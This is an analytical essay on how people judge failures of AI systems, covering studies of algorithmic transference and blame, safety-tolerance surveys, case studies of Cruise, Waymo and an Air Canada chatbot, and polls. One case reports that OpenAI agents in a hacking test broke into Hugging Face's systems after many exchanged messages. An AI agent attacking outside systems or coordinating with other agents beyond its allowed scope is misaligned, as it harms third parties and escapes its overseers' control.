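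### From one algorithm to the next

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants on how far people generalise from a reported failure. In one, 205 people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had set the new figure, and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to get the same kind of calculation wrong in Kentucky. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

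Similar articles produced similar gaps in a nationally representative sample of 300 Americans (4.81 for those who read about an algorithm and 4.30 for the others) and among 202 people with a background in technology (5.30 and 4.78). The differences are modest. If you picked one reader of each version at random, the one who had read about an algorithm would give the higher rating about 60% of the time.

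Longoni and colleagues think people see algorithms as much alike and other people as individuals. In a study with 502 participants, the average similarity rating was 5.60 for algorithms and 4.46 for people. This difference statistically accounted for about 70% of the gap in expected failures. But participants predicted the next failure before they rated similarity, so some may have called the algorithms alike to justify their prediction. People who did well on a 16-question test of AI knowledge generalised just as much as those who did badly.

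A further study of 403 people is better evidence because the researchers directly changed how similar the algorithms seemed. Some participants read that different states used different contractors, whose algorithms had very little in common. Their average rating for the next algorithm was 4.64, compared with 5.28 among those who had not read this, and was close to the 4.45 for a person. If a general dislike of algorithms explained the higher rating, the rating should have stayed high despite that information. However, the wording came close to telling participants what to answer.

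The gap also disappeared when a person would make the final decision in the second state. That may have been reasonable, since a person might catch some of the algorithm's errors.

Generalising from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms can cost people money. In a study of 201 people who were pregnant or had young children, those who read about an algorithm's failure in another state were more reluctant to apply for family benefits than those who read about a person's failure (an average of 3.97 out of 7, compared with 2.93). None of these studies had participants rate the next algorithm before they read about a failure, so the gaps may include distrust that participants already had.

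### When generalising is sound

Longoni and colleagues note that government agencies buy or build their algorithms separately, so an error in Arkansas's algorithm may reveal little about Kentucky's. The cars in a robotaxi fleet run the same software, so one car's error can reveal more about the others.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that company A's software sometimes drives into closed lanes, and the same chance for company B's. One of A's cars then does it. The observer should now be almost certain that every car with that version has the fault. What to think about company B depends on how much the two systems have in common. If there is a 20% chance that they share the cause, for example because both learned from similar data, the chance that B's software has the fault rises to

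$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.28$$

If company A then installs a repair that has a 70% chance of working, the new version has a 30% chance of still having the fault. The same news therefore supports different conclusions about the cars on the road that day, the cars after the update, and a competitor's cars. A human driver entering a closed lane is much weaker evidence about other drivers, unless the signs were so confusing that anyone might have made the mistake.

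Recalls already treat copies of a system as sharing its faults, which is why Waymo's construction-zone recall covered its whole freeway-capable fleet. But an observer can be certain that all the cars share a fault without knowing whether it causes a failure once a week or once in ten years.

People also generalise from one kind of task to another, which is harder to justify. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) reproduces the abstract of a paper reporting laboratory experiments in which people expected AI to find the same tasks difficult as humans do. They concluded too much from an AI's failures on tasks that humans find easy and its successes on tasks that humans find hard. A car that brakes for a plastic bag looks incompetent, and it will probably brake for the next one, but it may still be better than a human driver at noticing a cyclist in the dark.

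### Who gets the blame

When a car with driver assistance crashes, the software and the supervising driver may both have made a mistake. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues had people read about imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who monitored the first and could override it. Either driver could be a human or a machine.

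In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver steered into a pedestrian. Participants put most of the blame on the driver who made the mistake, by 64 points on a 100-point scale in the first study, and it made little difference whether that driver was human. In other stories, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second did nothing, so both were at fault. Participants then blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine.

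The machine received less blame when a human was monitoring it. In the second study, its score for blame and responsibility was 76 when it drove alone, but 60 when it made the same mistake and a human monitor also failed to act. A company that sells driver assistance may therefore get less blame for a software error than a robotaxi company would for the same one.

Awad and colleagues conclude that the public may under-react to faults in cars with shared control, and that juries may be too lenient on manufacturers. They suggest setting the standard through federal safety rules instead of leaving it to the courts. Their later studies weaken the argument. When 375 people read the stories as realistic newspaper articles, the gap in blame was about 11 points. In a nationally representative sample of 2,000, it was only 2.6 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 4.3. The direction held in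 most demographic groups, but we can't infer much from a gap that small about what twelve jurors would decide after hearing days of evidence. The finding is therefore not a strong reason for federal rules, though there may be other good reasons for them.

People can also react more harshly to harm caused by something meant to protect them. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff (2003), in which participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing to one with a 1% chance of failing and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. Among 10,000 people, the second vaccine would leave 100 fewer unprotected and harm one. Shariff and colleagues suspect that carmakers invite the same reaction when they advertise self-driving cars mainly as a way to save lives, because each death then looks like a broken promise.

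### How much safer than a human?

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, studied how much risk people would accept. According to CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Cars* (2018), they surveyed 499 people in the Chinese city of Tianjin, who saw death rates for human-driven or self-driving cars and chose between "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" and "fully accept". The researchers compared the risks equal shares of people accepted for each kind of car, and found that self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's.

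Four to five times as safe means 75% to 80% fewer deaths. Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury crashes on city streets would meet that standard if deaths fell as much as injuries, but its record can't yet show whether they did. No fleet is anywhere near proving a hundredfold improvement. The researchers say in an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, that a single survey is not conclusive.

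Shariff and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,745 Americans and asked some of them how much more safely than the average human a self-driving car would have to drive before they would ride in it. Only 11% would ride in a car that was 10% safer. RAND's modelling, described earlier, found that releasing cars at about that level of safety would save the most lives in the long run.

One reason people want self-driving cars to be so safe is that they overrate their own driving. In one survey, the typical respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Those who rated themselves higher also wanted self-driving cars to be safer. In a second survey, the typical respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers.

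Overconfidence doesn't fully explain how safe people want self-driving cars to be. In an experiment with 1,925 people, half were told that most people overrate themselves. They lowered their own ranking from the 73rd percentile to the 61st and demanded less from a human taxi driver. However, they still demanded about as much from a self-driving car. Across the whole experiment, people wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%.

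These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because a slider from 0 to 100 encourages people to choose a value well above the middle, and the questions were about hypothetical cars. The answers also cover only what people want as passengers. Neither team asked what pedestrians would accept, even though pedestrians can't refuse to share the street with a self-driving car the way a passenger can refuse to ride in one. A regulator deciding when to allow these cars on public roads needs to know that too.

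### Four failures compared

The four cases below all made the news, but they differ in what happened, how the facts came out and what followed.

| Case | What happened | How the facts came out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise robotaxi, San Francisco, October 2023 | A human driver's car knocked a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 6 metres while pulling over. | Cruise's early public account left out the dragging. | California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks. |
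| Waymo robotaxi, Santa Monica, January 2026 | The car hit a nine-year-old near a school. The child had minor injuries. | Waymo told the regulator the same day and published its account five days later. | Two federal agencies opened investigations. |
| Air Canada chatbot, November 2022 | The chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline's rules did not allow this. | The customer complained and kept a screenshot. | A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. |
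| OpenAI agents, July 2026 | Agents in a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI then traced it to its own agents. | OpenAI paused some training, and a US senator opened an inquiry. |

#### Cruise

Cruise explained the dragging in a recall report to NHTSA in November 2023. Its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and after a side impact it was programmed to pull over. The error was systematic, because any Cruise car with that software would probably have done the same after the same kind of crash. But Cruise estimated that, without a repair, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury would happen only once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven roughly 5 million miles without a driver by then. At those rates, the chance of at least one such crash was between 5%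 and 39%, so either Cruise was somewhat unlucky or its estimate was optimistic.

Cruise suffered at least as much from how it described the crash as from the crash itself. When California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits, it said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. A law firm hired by Cruise reported that staff had tried to show regulators the full video, but that connection problems may have kept them from seeing the car dragging the pedestrian, and nobody mentioned it aloud. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete crash reports and admitted in a criminal settlement that it had filed a false report. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. The case can't show what would have happened if Cruise had described the crash fully on the first day.

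#### Santa Monica

The official findings on Waymo's collision are still incomplete. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV during school drop-off, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) lists the case as ongoing in *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, and says in its notice on the crash that it has not yet determined the probable cause. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) reports preliminary findings that the car detected the child and braked heavily, and that investigators found no evidence of speeding. The article opens by claiming that the report clears the car of recklessness, but the investigation can't support that claim without a stated cause.

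Waymo says its car slowed from 17 miles per hour to 6 before it hit the child, and that its peer-reviewed model shows an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 (Thubron, *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*). If the model is right, the car would have had more than five times as much energy at impact with a human driver.

But the comparison puts the human in the same situation, which leaves out how fast a careful driver would have gone past double-parked cars outside a school. Over a given distance, steady braking takes a fixed amount off the square of the speed. Here, that amount is

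$$17^2 - 6^2 = 253 \approx 15.9^2$$

A car travelling below 15.9 miles per hour would have stopped before reaching the child if it had started braking at the same point. This is only a rough guide, since a slower car would also have been further back when the child ran out. But it shows why the car's behaviour can't be judged on braking alone. NHTSA is investigating whether the car used appropriate caution so close to a school, and what it did after the impact.

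Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) summarises Waymo as saying that the car performed exactly as planned. If so, the collision was not a random slip, and Waymo's cars would drive past the next school in the same way. The public therefore needs to know whether the plan is a good one.

Waymo's trouble with school buses is more clearly systematic than the Santa Monica collision, although it has attracted less sympathy and fewer dramatic headlines than the injury to a child there. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of several such incidents, in which a car passed a stopped bus in Austin while children were getting on, eleven days before the Santa Monica collision. School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision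 with Student* reports that Waymo's cars kept passing the Austin school district's buses despite multiple attempts to correct the problem. Even when nobody has been hurt, a repeated error can be better evidence of future danger than a single collision that causes an injury.

#### Air Canada and OpenAI

In the Air Canada case, nobody outside the company can tell whether the chatbot gave every grieving customer the same wrong advice or only one in a thousand. The tribunal noted in February 2024 that the airline had provided no information about how the chatbot worked. The conversation was in November 2022, when few companies used large language models to talk to customers, so the case is weak evidence about today's chatbots.

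The error rate hardly mattered to the legal decision. The tribunal held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot, and rejected the airline's argument that, in effect, the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the advice accurate, and the customer had reasonably relied on it. A company whose chatbot is right 99.9% of the time could therefore still owe money to a customer who got a wrong answer.

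METR, which investigated the agents that attacked Hugging Face, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 had taken part, after many of them had exchanged messages. Because the agents had the same training and influenced one another, the attack is weaker evidence than 700 independent failures would be, but stronger evidence than a single freak accident. It happened during a test of hacking skills, so we can't use it to estimate how often agents that book flights or issue refunds would fail.

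Hugging Face disclosed the incident before OpenAI did, which shows a weakness in any system that relies on companies to report their own failures. OpenAI later published a technical report, and outside groups published theirs on the same day. That gave readers something to check OpenAI's account against, which people had lacked in the first weeks after the Cruise crash.

### Did public opinion move?

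The American Automobile Association (AAA) has asked Americans for years whether they would trust a self-driving vehicle or be afraid to ride in one. Dizikes (2017), in *3 Questions*, reports that in an early survey 78% were afraid and 19% were trusting. Shariff and colleagues report that 63% were afraid in October 2017 and 73% in April 2018. The fatal Uber crash in March 2018 probably contributed to the rise. But fear had fallen by 15 points earlier in 2017 without any comparable good news, so the survey results can also change substantially for other reasons.

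The Pew Research Center asks more broadly whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

| Year | AAA: afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle | Pew: more concerned than excited about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 55% | 38% |
| 2023 | 68% | 52% |
| 2024 | 66% | 51% |
| 2025 | 61% | 50% |

The AAA and Pew series both jumped between 2022 and 2023, and both 2023 surveys came before the Cruise crash in October. AAA's next survey, a few months after the crash, found fear two points lower, a change within the margin of error, which suggests that the crash did not frighten the country as a whole. It could still have changed minds in San Francisco, or made people who were already afraid more certain. The rise in Pew's series is more likely to have come from ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and the publicity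 that followed than from any one failure.

AAA's later surveys also let people say that they are unsure. In 2025, 13% said they would trust a self-driving vehicle and about a quarter were undecided, whereas hardly anyone was undecided in 2017. The earlier and later results therefore don't form one continuous series. The 2025 figures for both surveys also predate the Santa Monica collision and the attack on Hugging Face, so they don't reflect people's reactions to either event.

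The market research firm J.D. Power has found that robotaxi riders have much more confidence in self-driving cars than other people do. Shariff and colleagues mention many anecdotes of passengers who lost their fear soon after getting in, and then trusted the car too much. But people who are already confident are more likely to book a ride. A better test of whether riding builds confidence would offer free rides by lottery to people who had never taken one, and later compare the confidence of winners and losers.

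San Francisco is the closest thing to a natural experiment. In polls by GrowSF, a local political group, support for robotaxis rose from 44% in 2023 to 67% in 2025. The Cruise crash had happened in the city, but by 2025 Waymo's cars were an everyday sight there. Familiarity with the cars may explain the change, or the disappearance of the company that people were angry with, but a poll can't separate the two.

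Anthropic's study of more than 80,000 users of its chatbot, Claude, found that unreliability was the concern they mentioned most often. These users had probably encountered wrong answers themselves. The result doesn't describe the general public, and it doesn't mean that most users mentioned unreliability. But it suggests that using a chatbot doesn't remove worries about its mistakes in the way that riding in a robotaxi seems to remove fear. This may be because passengers can feel that a ride went well, while chatbot users often can't tell whether an answer was right.

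### A count without a denominator

NHTSA's query into Waymo's school-bus repair, mentioned earlier, shows how a count can mislead. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its…*, the regulator found that most of the reported incidents came after the repair. The later incidents prove that the repair was incomplete, but not that it made no difference or made things worse. Judging whether it helped requires knowing how many stopped buses the cars met before and after it.

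Suppose that the cars had 10 violations before the repair and 15 after it.

| | Violations | Stopped buses met | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 10 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| After it, if the fleet grew and drove for a year | 15 | 300,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| After it, if the cars met no more buses than before | 15 | 20,000 | 1 in 1,333 |

In both versions of the story, 60% of the violations came after the repair. In one, the repair cut the danger at each bus by 90%, while in the other the violation rate rose, although there were so few violations that the increase could easily be chance.

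Fleet size is a poor substitute for the number of buses. NHTSA's notice on the Santa Monica collision lists one incident and an estimated 3,067 vehicles, but gives no count of miles, trips or school zones. A car that spent a month in a garage counts the same in that total as one that drove past schools every morning. Thubron mentions an earlier investigation that began with 17 crashes and five possible traffic violations. Those numbers have the same problem. They were a good reason to investigate, but they couldn't show whether the cars were worse than human drivers.

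### What to publish after a failure

A company that wants the public to judge a failure fairly should give five pieces of information. The examples continue with the invented school bus figures, in the version where the repair helped.

1. **The number of uses.** "Our cars met 300,000 stopped school buses in the past year." The unit should match the failure, so a chatbot's owner would count questions about refunds, not all conversations.
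2. **Earlier cases.** "They illegally passed 15 of them, and 10 in the months before that." The count should include cases that hurt nobody, separated by software version, and say how the company found them. If it relies on complaints, the true number is probably higher.
3. **The cause.** The account should say what the system detected, what it did and what it should have done. It should also say whether every copy would do the same. If the company doesn't know the cause, a list of the explanations it has ruled out is more useful than a guess.
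4. **The chance of recurrence.** "We expect about one violation in 20,000 buses, and the rate could be anywhere from one in 12,000 to one in 36,000." That range treats the 15 cases as independent, so it would be wider if several happened on the same street in the same week. The company should name the versions, cities and conditions that the estimate covers.
5. **Evidence for the repair.** "We installed new software on 1 March" describes an action, not a result. To show with 95% confidence that the new rate is below one in 20,000, the cars would have to pass about 60,000 stopped buses correctly without a single violation. Until they have, the company can publish the count so far, and let someone outside the company check it.

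A company that speaks within a day or two will not have all of this. It can say which parts are missing and when it expects to supply them, and readers can hold it to that date. But it has no excuse for leaving out what it already knows. Cruise's staff knew by the morning after the crash that the car had dragged the woman, but the company kept giving reporters an account that ended when the car first stopped.
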